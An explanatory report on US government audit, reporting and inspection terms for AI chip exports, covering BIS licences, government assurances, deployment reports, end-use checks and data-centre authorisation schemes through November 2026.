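# Audit, reporting and inspection terms in AI chip exports between governments

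## What is an AI chip export licence, and whom does it bind?

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run artificial intelligence models. When a government allows a large shipment of them to go abroad, the new owner could resell the chips, move them, or rent them to someone the government would have refused. So the government may ask for terms such as reports on where the chips are and who uses them, audits, visits by inspectors, and limits on resale and on use over a network. The supplier government is the one whose permission the export needs, and the recipient government is that of the country where the chips go into service. The supplier government is usually the United States, because its law covers most advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

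The main legal instrument is the export licence, a government's permission for a named exporter to send controlled goods to named recipients for a stated use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces these licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence condition is a duty attached to a licence, such as filing reports or admitting inspectors.

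The US government grants an AI chip export licence to a company, not to the recipient country's government, even when presidents and ministers announce the deal. A recipient government, such as that of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), owes only what it has promised separately, in what US regulations call a government-to-government assurance.

### Who applies and who decides

Only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export goods from the country, and the applicant must be the exporter, meaning the party with authority to decide on the shipment and control it. For a re-export, which is a shipment of controlled goods from one foreign country to another, BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on applications, also allows a foreign party to the sale to apply. In both cases, the applicant must name everyone in the transaction, including the purchaser, the "ultimate consignee"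 who receives the goods, and the end user. The host government is listed only if it is buying or using the chips.

BIS officials then examine the goods, their stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application. Under BIS's *Part 750*, which covers the handling of applications, a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. Disputes go first to an interagency committee whose chair decides, then to a more senior committee that votes, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and as a last resort to the President. BIS must settle an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. But this period can pause while officials check the recipient, negotiate conditions, or wait for a foreign government's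 assurance, and a large chip export may well involve all three.

Higher levels of government can decide which kinds of application have a chance of approval. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing its November 2026 rule on remote access, which is the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them.

During the review, a department may support an application only on certain conditions, or BIS may give notice that it intends to deny the licence and list the changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to answer, and the two sides can suspend the timetable while they get the foreign buyer to agree to the changes. Even a licence without special conditions covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, for example, a licence does not allow resale unless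 the exporter asked for that permission. Licences generally last four years.

### From the chipmaker to the host state

In a hypothetical but ordinary sale, an American chipmaker designs a processor and a factory in Taiwan makes it. An American server maker buys the processors, builds them into servers in Texas, and sells the servers to a data centre operator in a Gulf state. A software company in another country rents computing time from the operator.

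The server maker is the exporter, so it applies for the licence and holds it. It is responsible for the licence's proper use and for every condition except those directed at another party. The chipmaker sold its processors inside the United States and may not appear on the licence.

BIS can direct licence conditions at the operator even though the operator never applied for the licence. According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*, every licence carries wording that makes the applicant responsible for telling consignees and end users what the licence covers and which conditions apply to them. Part 750 requires the exporter to do this in writing and, where the licence calls for it, to collect a written acknowledgement. If BIS wants the operator to report each quarter, it therefore puts that condition in the server maker's licence, and the server maker must pass it on to the operator.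 If the operator stops reporting, BIS has much more power over the American company than over the foreign company that has the servers.

The software company is even further removed from the licence, because it rents a service and receives no goods. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network falls outside the EAR. American officials worked around this by attaching conditions to the hardware. A condition on the servers can require the operator to screen its customers, and the operator passes the restriction on in its rental contracts. The November 2026 rule narrowed the gap by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve certain foreign companies on a large scale.

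The licence does not name the Gulf state, so a condition obliging the operator to admit American inspectors would not oblige the state to give them visas, or to refrain from passing a law that forbids the operator to let them in. The United States needs a promise from the state itself to secure those things.

### What a government assurance adds

Part 750 covers applications that BIS would have to reject without an assurance from the recipient government. Officials have five days to send a request for the assurance to the Secretary of State, who has ten days to put it to the other government. BIS then issues the licence within five days of receiving the assurance. The regulation describes these as assurances of "suitable end-use", a term broad enough to cover many kinds of promise. A recipient government might promise to keep the chips from a particular military user, to let American officials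 visit, or to hold its own companies to the conditions they accepted.

The promise creates a duty in international law if it is made in a signed agreement that both states regard as binding, but usually only a political duty if it is made in a joint statement at a summit. Part 750 sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promise, though the United States can refuse the next licence or tighten the rules for the whole country. If the host government prevents a check on the recipient before licensing, BIS also takes that into account in its decision and can hold it against the applicant.

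A recipient government can impose duties on its own companies under its own law, and it sometimes issues a document for the exporter to file with the licence application. Under Part 748, any such duties add to the American conditions and do not change US law. The data centre operator may therefore owe its own state different duties from those it owes under the licence.

### Why US law reaches chips from Taiwan

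Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without passing through the United States. The EAR still cover three classes of goods abroad: American-made goods, foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, even if none of their parts came from America.

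The third class matters most for AI chips. Engineers design them with American software, and the factories depend on American equipment and know-how. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS generally applies a product test (whether the item came from the listed technology or software, or from a plant that did) and a country test (where the item is going). For advanced computing chips, the country test has covered the whole world since the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In November 2026 BIS scrapped most of that rule but kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats as a major development. A chip shipped directly from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur is therefore still subject to American rules, but whether the shipment needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use.

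The route can still matter, because the more lenient policy that BIS adopted for China in January 2026 applies only to exports from the United States. A processor from Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can benefit, and President Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on that entry, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

### Measuring a chip

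The rules sort chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The regulation counts "multiply-accumulate" steps and doubles them, because each step contains one multiplication and one addition; the result is the same. Nvidia's H200, a chip that figures in several of the rules, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

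1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which precision a manufacturer advertises. The H200 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. That figure would give a TPP of 31,664, but the official calculation excludes the speed gained by skipping zeros. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) confirms this by listing the H200 as an example of a chip below a limit of 21,000.

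TPP also adds up across chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 758 H200s.

### Four ways to ship lawfully

An exporter does not always need a licence, and the alternatives differ in where the terms come from.

| Route | What the exporter does | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Applies to BIS; one licence can cover many shipments | The application and the conditions on that licence |
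| Licence exception | Checks that the sale meets published criteria, then ships without applying | The text of the exception in the EAR |
| Validated end user | Ships to a recipient that BIS has vetted in advance | The recipient's own authorisation |
| Licence-free treatment | Ships, because no licence requirement applies | The general rules of the EAR, including those on forbidden users and uses |

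*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, applies three of these routes in the UAE. Microsoft can receive advanced chips there without a licence, and can bring in thermal cameras for its data centres under a licence exception. G42, an Emirati AI company, can also receive the chips without a licence but cannot use the exception. An Emirati company that BIS has not listed still needs a licence for the same chips.

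The choice of route matters for oversight because licence conditions can lapse. Under Part 750, once the goods qualify for a licence exception or need no licence, exporters and foreign consignees are no longer bound by conditions that exist only because of the licence, including any duty to report or to let inspectors in. The goods remain subject to the EAR, and BIS can still punish earlier breaches.

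If an earlier licence required G42 to file reports on its chips, on a plain reading that duty ended in July 2026. BIS might argue otherwise, since the new treatment applies to a listed recipient and not to the chip itself. G42's listing lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and Part 750 has no provision for restoring old conditions. A supplier government that wants its reporting terms to outlast a change in the rules would do better to put them in a government assurance or a contract as well.

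### Oversight and control

Reports, audits and inspections provide oversight, which means that the supplier government learns what happens to the chips. Location verification also provides oversight, by confirming through technical means roughly where a chip is without stopping it from working. Control means being able to stop the chips from being used. Remote disable would provide control, by giving someone outside the data centre a technical means to stop or limit a chip.

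A licence gives BIS much more control over chips that have not yet been delivered than over chips already in use. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and it can order a shipment that is already on its way to turn back or unload. Once the servers are running in the Gulf, revocation stops further deliveries, but the machines keep working unless the operator switches them off. BIS does claim legal authority over chips in use. CM Trade Law (2026), a blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in May 2026 BIS told bona fide data centre operators that its new guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already serve the restricted companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat concerns future deliveries, so a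 customer that already has all the chips it wants has less to fear from it.

### Policy turns, October 2022 to November 2026

The requirements have changed so often that any statement about who needs a licence holds only for a given date.

- October 2022: BIS imposes licence requirements on advanced chips and supercomputers for China.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widens the controls, which from November also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
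- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement with new exceptions and a revised validated end user scheme for data centres.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce that rule, the subject of GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026); the United States and the UAE agree a technology framework.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that approved customers in China may buy some AI chips.
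- January 2026: BIS replaces its presumption of denial for H200-class exports to China with case-by-case review.
- February 2026: A replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule reaches the White House for review, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that advanced chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need a licence.
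- July 2026: BIS gives UAE government agencies and listed companies licence-free access to advanced chips.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts large-scale remote access, and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

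## What must buyers report about the chips they receive?

A deployment report, made after an export, states how many chips a buyer holds, at which sites, in what condition and for whose use. The United States has no single form for it, but the published rules contain several partial versions, written in different years for different goods and recipients. BIS can also add reporting duties to individual licences, but it does not publish those licences. The reporting terms of the Gulf deals are not public either.

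### From shipment to disposal

One reporting duty, written for high-performance computers, falls on the exporter. Part 743 of the EAR, BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* rule, requires a company that ships such a computer to certain countries, including China, to file a report by the end of the following month. The report gives the licence number, the end user's address, the carrier, the waybill number, and the model and serial numbers of the goods. With the serial numbers, BIS can later ask to see a particular machine rather than any machine of that model. But an AI server commonly holds eight processors, and BIS could not tell from a server's serial number whether someone had removed any of them.

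In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user scheme to data centres outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the data centre operator had to report to BIS twice a year on its stock of chips, its use of them and its customers. The exporter had to tell the operator in writing what it was shipping, so that the operator knew what should arrive.

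In January 2025 BIS revised the scheme through the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The new guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces as they stood in August 2026, were more demanding. They called for each facility's count to include chips awaiting installation and chips lost through failure, damage or resale. BIS confirmed in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidelines are therefore better evidence of what American officials wanted to know than of what buyers file.

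| Event | What goes on record | Who reports | When | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | End user, carrier, waybill, model and serial numbers | Exporter | By the end of the following month | Part 743 (computers) |
| Delivery | Date of receipt and who received the chips | Operator | By 15 July and 15 January | 2024 scheme |
| Theft, loss or tampering on the way | The incident | Operator | Within 30 days | 2025 guidelines |
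| Installation | Number and type of chips at each facility, with those not yet installed | Operator | 1 February and 1 August | 2025 guidelines |
| Failure, damage, relocation or resale | The resulting change in the count | Operator | 1 February and 1 August | 2025 guidelines |
| Retirement | Wiping and disposal procedures that an outsider can verify | Operator | No set date | 2025 guidelines |
| Change of customer | Current customers and what they use the chips for | Operator | By 15 July and 15 January; material changes promptly | 2024 scheme |

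None of these texts has a separate entry for repairs. A chip returned to its maker would presumably appear as a failure or a relocation, and its replacement would arrive under a new serial number. Unless the operator links the two numbers, the old chip will appear to be missing and the new one will appear to be an unexplained addition.

If the exporter reports what it shipped and the operator separately reports what it has, BIS can compare records that two companies made for different reasons. BIS can't make that comparison if the operator sends its figures to the exporter, which then copies them into a single return. Under the November 2026 rule, whoever exports or transfers chips to US-headquartered companies in five countries has a new duty to report.

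As of March 2026, chip factories also had to report to BIS each quarter how many advanced chips they had sold to certain designers, along with a form on how they had vetted those designers. They could leave out designers on BIS's approved list, so the reports are more useful for spotting unfamiliar designers than for counting the industry's whole output.

### The January 2026 rule for China

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips is the most detailed published example of what the United States asks about a sale to China. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the processor and its memory chips, and it matters because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. The H200 is well within both limits, with a memory bandwidth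 of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. A chip that exceeds either limit remains under a presumption of denial.

BIS then requires the applicant to certify several things, with supporting evidence:

- The sale will not delay any American order for the applicant's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale.
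- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves.

Since every unit of a given model has the same TPP, the second certification amounts to counting units. If American customers had received a million units, up to 500,000 could go to China. A server maker applying for a licence would have to get those totals from the chipmaker.

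The applicant must also collect information from the Chinese buyer and pass it to BIS, including descriptions of the site's physical security and the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures (its checks on the people who rent its computing power). The information also includes a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify two restrictions on the buyer and its cloud customers. They may not transfer model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) from these chips to a user the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

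The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control, and earn nothing from the export except its fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. The test would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip under an H200 licence, but it does not show where the chip goes next.

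Nearly all of these duties apply before shipment. The specifications, American sales figures, screening procedures and customer list support the application, and the laboratory's certificate must reach BIS before the chips leave. After shipment, the buyer must still screen its customers, keep barred parties out and hold on to the model weights. But the rule sets no date for reporting on any of this, and it does not require a periodic inventory or an updated customer list.

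BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, and it may have required regular reports in individual licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the rule as, in effect, making buyers adopt a compliance framework and demonstrate it to the US government's satisfaction. That is a fair description of the entry test, but under the published text the buyer has to pass it only once, before it receives the chips.

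### What sales followed

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped, but gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also left such sales out of its next forecast. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricted imports. According to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

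The January rule covers shipment, and its text does not require anyone to tell BIS whether the chips in the Hong Kong warehouse are still there. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so under those controls the chips have already arrived. If they were shipped under the January rule, the exporters should have filed every certificate before the chips left the United States.

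The public figures are also hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another quarter, some of the chips may not have been sold yet, or the estimate may be wrong. A list of serial numbers with an owner and a location for each would help BIS find out which explanation is right.

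### Reconciling 35,000 chips

Checking a deployment report mostly involves subtraction. In a hypothetical case, a licence covers 35,000 H200s and the exporter has sent all of them to one operator.

shipped = installed + spares + returned for repair + unexplained

35,000 = 33,600 + 900 + 300 + 200

The exporter reports how many chips it shipped. The operator reports how many are installed and how many are held as spares, and the chipmaker's repair centre can confirm how many were returned. Nobody reports the remainder, which BIS calculates by subtracting the installed, spare and returned chips from the number shipped.

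A gap of 200 chips is about 0.6 per cent of the licence, but it would fill 25 eight-processor servers, enough to make a useful machine. The chips' combined TPP is about 3.2 million (200 × 15,832), roughly a quarter of the threshold for the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The gap would prove only that the records do not account for 200 chips on the reporting date. BIS could reasonably demand an explanation, but there are possible causes other than diversion. A consignment might be waiting in customs, technicians might have scrapped dead chips without filling in the form, or the repair centre might have sent replacements that the operator has not yet entered.

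Serial numbers help narrow down why chips are unaccounted for. If the 200 missing numbers all belong to 25 servers in the same consignment, BIS should look at what happened to that delivery. If they are scattered across hundreds of servers, failures and poor paperwork are more likely. The pattern doesn't prove the cause, though, because a thief could also take one chip from each server.

Totals can also hide a larger loss. Suppose that 500 chips have gone but the operator has entered 300 of the installed ones twice. The reported gap is still 200:

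35,000 = (33,300 + 300 counted twice) + 900 + 300 + 200

A comparison of serial numbers would expose the duplicates at once.

BIS would also need to decide how large a gap to tolerate, since chip counts at a data centre of this size will rarely match exactly. Even with a tolerance of 1 per cent, an operator could lose 1 per cent of its chips between each half-yearly report without triggering an inquiry if each report started from the previous count. Over the eight reports of a four-year licence, that comes to about 2,700 chips. Measuring every gap against the original 35,000 avoids this problem.

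### What a report cannot show

An operator that wanted to deceive BIS could hide missing chips by copying the exporter's list of serial numbers and declaring all 35,000 present. Other records might reveal the deception, for instance if they showed that a chip listed as installed had been sent for repair in another country. Otherwise, someone would have to inspect the machines in person.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed more checks of this kind in June 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), they wanted BIS to work with chip companies to verify customers' addresses, ask how and where customers plan to use the chips, and regularly audit distributors' sales data. The audits look the most useful for catching false entries, because the operator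 doesn't control a distributor's books. The proposed whistleblower programme would also help catch them, since an employee may know that a report is false even when no document shows it.

Even an honest report is out of date when it arrives. Under the 2024 scheme, the report for January to June was due on 15 July. If a chip left the building on 1 July, its absence would first show in the next report, due on 15 January, 198 days after the chip left. The scheme also required operators to report material changes promptly, but an operator that was diverting chips would be very unlikely to do so. Quarterly reports would roughly halve the delay but double the paperwork.

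Customer lists have a different weakness, which is that an operator knows who signed the contract and pays the bill but may not know who is using the computing power. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary abroad under an unfamiliar name, or rent through a reseller that has customers of its own. The January rule therefore requires information on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and the November rule requires data centres and exporters to look into direct and indirect ownership. These requirements make concealment harder, but the information still comes largely from the customer's own documents, and the operator judging it earns money by accepting the customer. On screening, the January rule requires only a description of the buyer's procedures, so BIS does not learn how many customers the buyer has turned away.

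### Trade secrets and customer names

A buyer may have legitimate commercial reasons to object to these reports. A count at each facility reveals how much computing power a company has, how fast it is expanding and how much of its equipment is idle. A competitor could use that information when bidding for the same customers. If the report goes through the exporter, the exporter also sees how badly the buyer needs its next order before setting the price.

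The 2024 scheme addressed the second problem by having operators report directly to BIS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, partly addresses the first by generally protecting licensing information from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. Neither measure helps a buyer that wants to keep its capacity from the US government itself, and a state-backed company in the Gulf or in China may care about that at least as much as keeping it from competitors.

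Customer privacy is the harder objection, because the operator is disclosing information about other people. A cloud customer may have promised its own clients confidentiality, and even the fact that a drug company or a ministry has rented a thousand chips can be sensitive. One answer is that BIS has asked who the customers are and broadly what they do, but has not asked for their data. An operator could report that a customer is training a language model without handing over the model or its training data. The January rule also limits the list to customers linked to eight places. That list might be short for an operator in Brazil, but it would include nearly all of a Chinese cloud company's customers.

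BIS made a larger concession to data centres applying for validated end user status. They had to list current and potential customers "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances", so an operator did not have to break its own country's privacy law to satisfy an American regulation. But a recipient government could also pass a law against disclosing cloud customers, which would let its operators omit the names without breaking the American rule.

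The January rule has no such exemption for its customer list. If Chinese law prevents a buyer from naming its cloud customers, the exporter cannot complete the certification, and the application goes back to a presumption of denial. As a compromise, an outside assessor might read the list and certify that it contains no barred party, so that BIS never sees the names. The 2025 guidelines already used accredited assessors to certify each data centre's security every year. But the assessor would work from the same documents as the operator, and the two governments would have to agree on an assessor they trust with them.

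## Who may inspect a foreign data centre, and what can an inspection show?

An operator that has sold some of its chips can still file a report that looks correct, so a supplier government needs independent evidence to check it against. The government can audit the records, rely on an outside firm, or send its own officials.

An audit of records compares documents with each other, such as orders with waybills, waybills with stock lists, and rental contracts with invoices. BIS can do much of this from Washington, and the EAR require exporters to keep the relevant records for five years. If the auditor sees only the operator's own files, the audit may show only that those files are consistent with each other.

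An outside audit firm can inspect the data centre in person. Its auditors work under a private contract, so a host government may find them easier to accept than foreign officials. But the operator usually chooses and pays the firm, which gives the firm a financial interest in keeping the operator's business. The January 2026 rule on chips for China limits this conflict of interest for its testing laboratories, but a legal alert on JD Supra notes that they must work in the United States, so they never see the data centre.

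Visiting officials may have intelligence that the operator and auditors lack, and their own agency can act on what they find. But they need the host government's permission.

| Method | Does the host government have to agree? | Good at finding | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of records | Usually not, though local law may restrict disclosure | Mismatched shipments, duplicate entries | Files that agree with each other but not with the building |
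| Audit by an outside firm | Rarely, unless the firm is gathering evidence for a foreign state | Missing equipment, poor security | An auditor that depends on the operator for work |
| Visit by officials | Yes | Missing equipment, sham companies | Long notice, which gives the operator time to prepare |

### Why a licence does not open the door

A licence condition can oblige an operator to admit American inspectors, but it gives the inspectors no authority on foreign soil. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in its 1927 *Lotus* judgment that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. If a Gulf data centre refused to admit an American official, the official could not force entry or expect the local police to do so. BIS could treat the refusal as a breach of the licence and punish the operator later, mostly by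 cutting off its supplies.

Even if the operator consents, the host state may object to foreign officials doing official work on its territory. Article 271 of Switzerland's criminal code makes it a crime to carry out, without authorisation, acts for a foreign state that properly belong to a public authority. This can apply to private investigators as well as officials. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies unless the Chinese authorities approve. Because BIS has a law enforcement arm, an operator in China might be free to show visiting BIS officials its servers but not its customer logs without that approval.

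To inspect a foreign data centre, the supplier government needs permission from the host state as well as the operator. The state can give it in a government assurance, in a standing arrangement for visits, or case by case.

### How an end-use check runs

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that the recipient and the use are as declared. BIS makes some checks before it decides on a licence, to find out whether the buyer exists, does the business it claims and could plausibly use the goods. It makes others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. For a large chip order, a check normally goes through these steps:

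1. **Selection.** BIS analysts look through licence applications, shipping records, tips and intelligence for transactions that seem odd. A company founded last spring that orders 5,000 processors for an address in an office block would be an obvious candidate.
2. **Notice.** An export control officer (a BIS official posted to an American embassy or consulate) or a team from the United States asks for the visit. Depending on the country, the request goes to a ministry, to the company, or to both.
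3. **Consent.** The host government may agree, insist on sending its own officials along, propose a later date, or simply not reply.
4. **The visit.** The officers confirm the address, question the staff, and compare the equipment with the licence and shipping papers. They have no power to search or seize, so they see what the company shows them.
5. **The finding.** The officers may be satisfied, may find something wrong, or may be unable to reach a conclusion.
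6. **The consequences.** A good result supports the next licence. After a bad one BIS can refuse or revoke licences, open an investigation, or put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for some or all goods subject to the EAR and often can't get one.

Advance notice gives an honest company time to find the goods and the paperwork, but it also gives a dishonest one time to hide that chips are missing. Air freight takes a few days, so an operator with three weeks' warning could borrow back chips it had sent abroad and return them after the visit. Shorter notice would make this harder, but the host government usually has a say in how short it is.

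### China and the Unverified List

The United States and China have had an arrangement for these visits since 2004, when the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters known as the end-use visit understanding. American officers send their requests to the ministry, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. Under the EAR, exporters must obtain an end-user statement from the ministry for most licensed goods worth more than $50,000 and for licensed computers of any value, so the ministry knows about the goods before anyone asks to see them. A handful of H200s would exceed the $50,000 threshold.

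The understanding gave BIS a procedure but no way to make the ministry set a date for a visit. By early 2022 BIS had a backlog of Chinese companies it had been unable to visit, partly because of China's pandemic restrictions. In February it put 33 of them on its Unverified List.

The Unverified List names foreign parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm. Under section 744.15 of the EAR, BIS may list a company because the company cannot account for the goods, because officers cannot find it, or because its government's lack of cooperation prevented an end-use check. A listing does not accuse the company of a breach, but exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for sales to it. Before shipping goods that need no licence, they must obtain a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks.

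Two units of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese drug manufacturer, were among the 33. The company said that the goods were parts for its bioreactors and that pandemic restrictions had delayed the checks. Its shares still fell by more than a fifth in a day. BIS removed one unit in October 2022 and the other in December, after officials completed their checks.

In October 2022 BIS also decided that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, it would start adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would start moving the company to the Entity List. Chinese officials began to schedule more visits, and BIS removed more than 20 Chinese parties from the Unverified List that December and another 27 in August 2023. In Russia the checks did not take place, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List.

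The timetable probably helped in China, but China was also lifting its pandemic restrictions at the end of 2022, and the August 2023 removals came days before the US Commerce Secretary visited Beijing. The Russian cases suggest a limit to punishing companies for what their government has done, as BIS did. This works only if the government minds losing the trade, and by late 2022 Russia had already lost most of its access to American technology.

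For AI chips, the Unverified List adds little in China, where buyers of advanced processors already need a licence and BIS can refuse it. It could matter more in the UAE. If BIS could not check an Emirati company that has had licence-free access since July 2026, it could list that company, and every exporter would then need the signed statement before shipping to it. BIS could also act against the country. In its November 2026 rule, it threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" of its remote access controls with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. Refusing a visit is not in itself evasion, but BIS could argue that a government's repeated refusals were.

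### The 2024 terms for data centres

The validated end user rule of October 2024 is the fullest published set of American inspection terms for data centres. The End-User Review Committee decides which operators qualify, and its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

Under the Federal Register text, the scheme combined duties on the operator with promises from its government:

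- **Records.** Exporters, re-exporters and operators had to keep records of what they shipped and received. BIS would review these periodically and could ask to do so on site.
- **Reports.** Besides the operator's half-yearly return on stock, use and customers, any company that re-exported chips to the operator had to report the quantity, value and destination twice a year.
- **On-site reviews.** Someone with authority to bind the operator had to sign an agreement to let US officials verify its compliance with the terms.
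- **Security.** The operator had to describe its physical protection, its rules on staff access, its logging and monitoring, how it identified cloud tenants, and how it would investigate incidents. It also had to plan to keep Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the data centre's supply chain.
- **Movement.** The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needed separate permission to send them abroad.
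- **Host-government assurances.** The committee would consider whether the host state had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. An operator that wanted the status needed its national government to approach the Commerce and State Departments.

The committee could add conditions in the approval letter. The rule's examples include a ban on supplying computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern, and inspections by US officials "as necessary". BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the authorisation at any time.

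The regulation's review clause let BIS check certifications, records and reports, and it could do this from an office using documents such as a stock list. The signed agreement let officials check the conditions of the authorisation, such as physical security, but they would need to see the machine hall to do so. Neither document bound the host state, which is presumably why the regulation involved the national government from the start.

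BIS's right to review records of earlier shipments was better protected than an ordinary licence condition. If the chips later stopped needing a licence, the operator's conditions on them would lapse, as they do under Part 750, and BIS could no longer require new reports or hold the operator to its security plan. But it could still review the earlier records and investigate where the original chips had gone.

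BIS can also easily withdraw validated status. In 2025 the committee removed the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older scheme for factories in China and India. BIS described this as closing a loophole, not as the result of a failed inspection. An operator could therefore pass every review and still lose its status because policy changed.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule changed, and what is left of it

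The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data centre authorisation into universal and national status. Companies headquartered in the United States or a short list of close allies could apply for universal status, which would let them build data centres in most of the world, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. Companies from other countries, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time.

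According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company with national status under the rule would get its own allocation of computing power, separate from the cap on its host country. A company with universal status had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the listed allies, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. To verify those percentages, inspectors would need a reliable count of the company's AI computing power worldwide, which they can't get by visiting one data centre.

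The security terms also became more specific. The 2024 rule had operators describe their own precautions. The 2025 version required them to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and added rules on ownership, staff and suppliers. The guidelines reproduced by CustomsMobile also called for a record of obeying US export law and respecting human rights, or at least a credible plan to do so.

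BIS also addressed data centres where one company owns the chips, another owns the building, and a third controls the network. It wanted the owner of the chips to apply, name the other companies involved, and obtain written assurances from them if asked. Otherwise, an inspector with permission only from the owner of the chips might be refused entry by the owner of the building.

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when a validated user was in an allied country with strong export controls.

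Most compliance duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, and some security requirements in January 2026, but BIS never enforced the rule.

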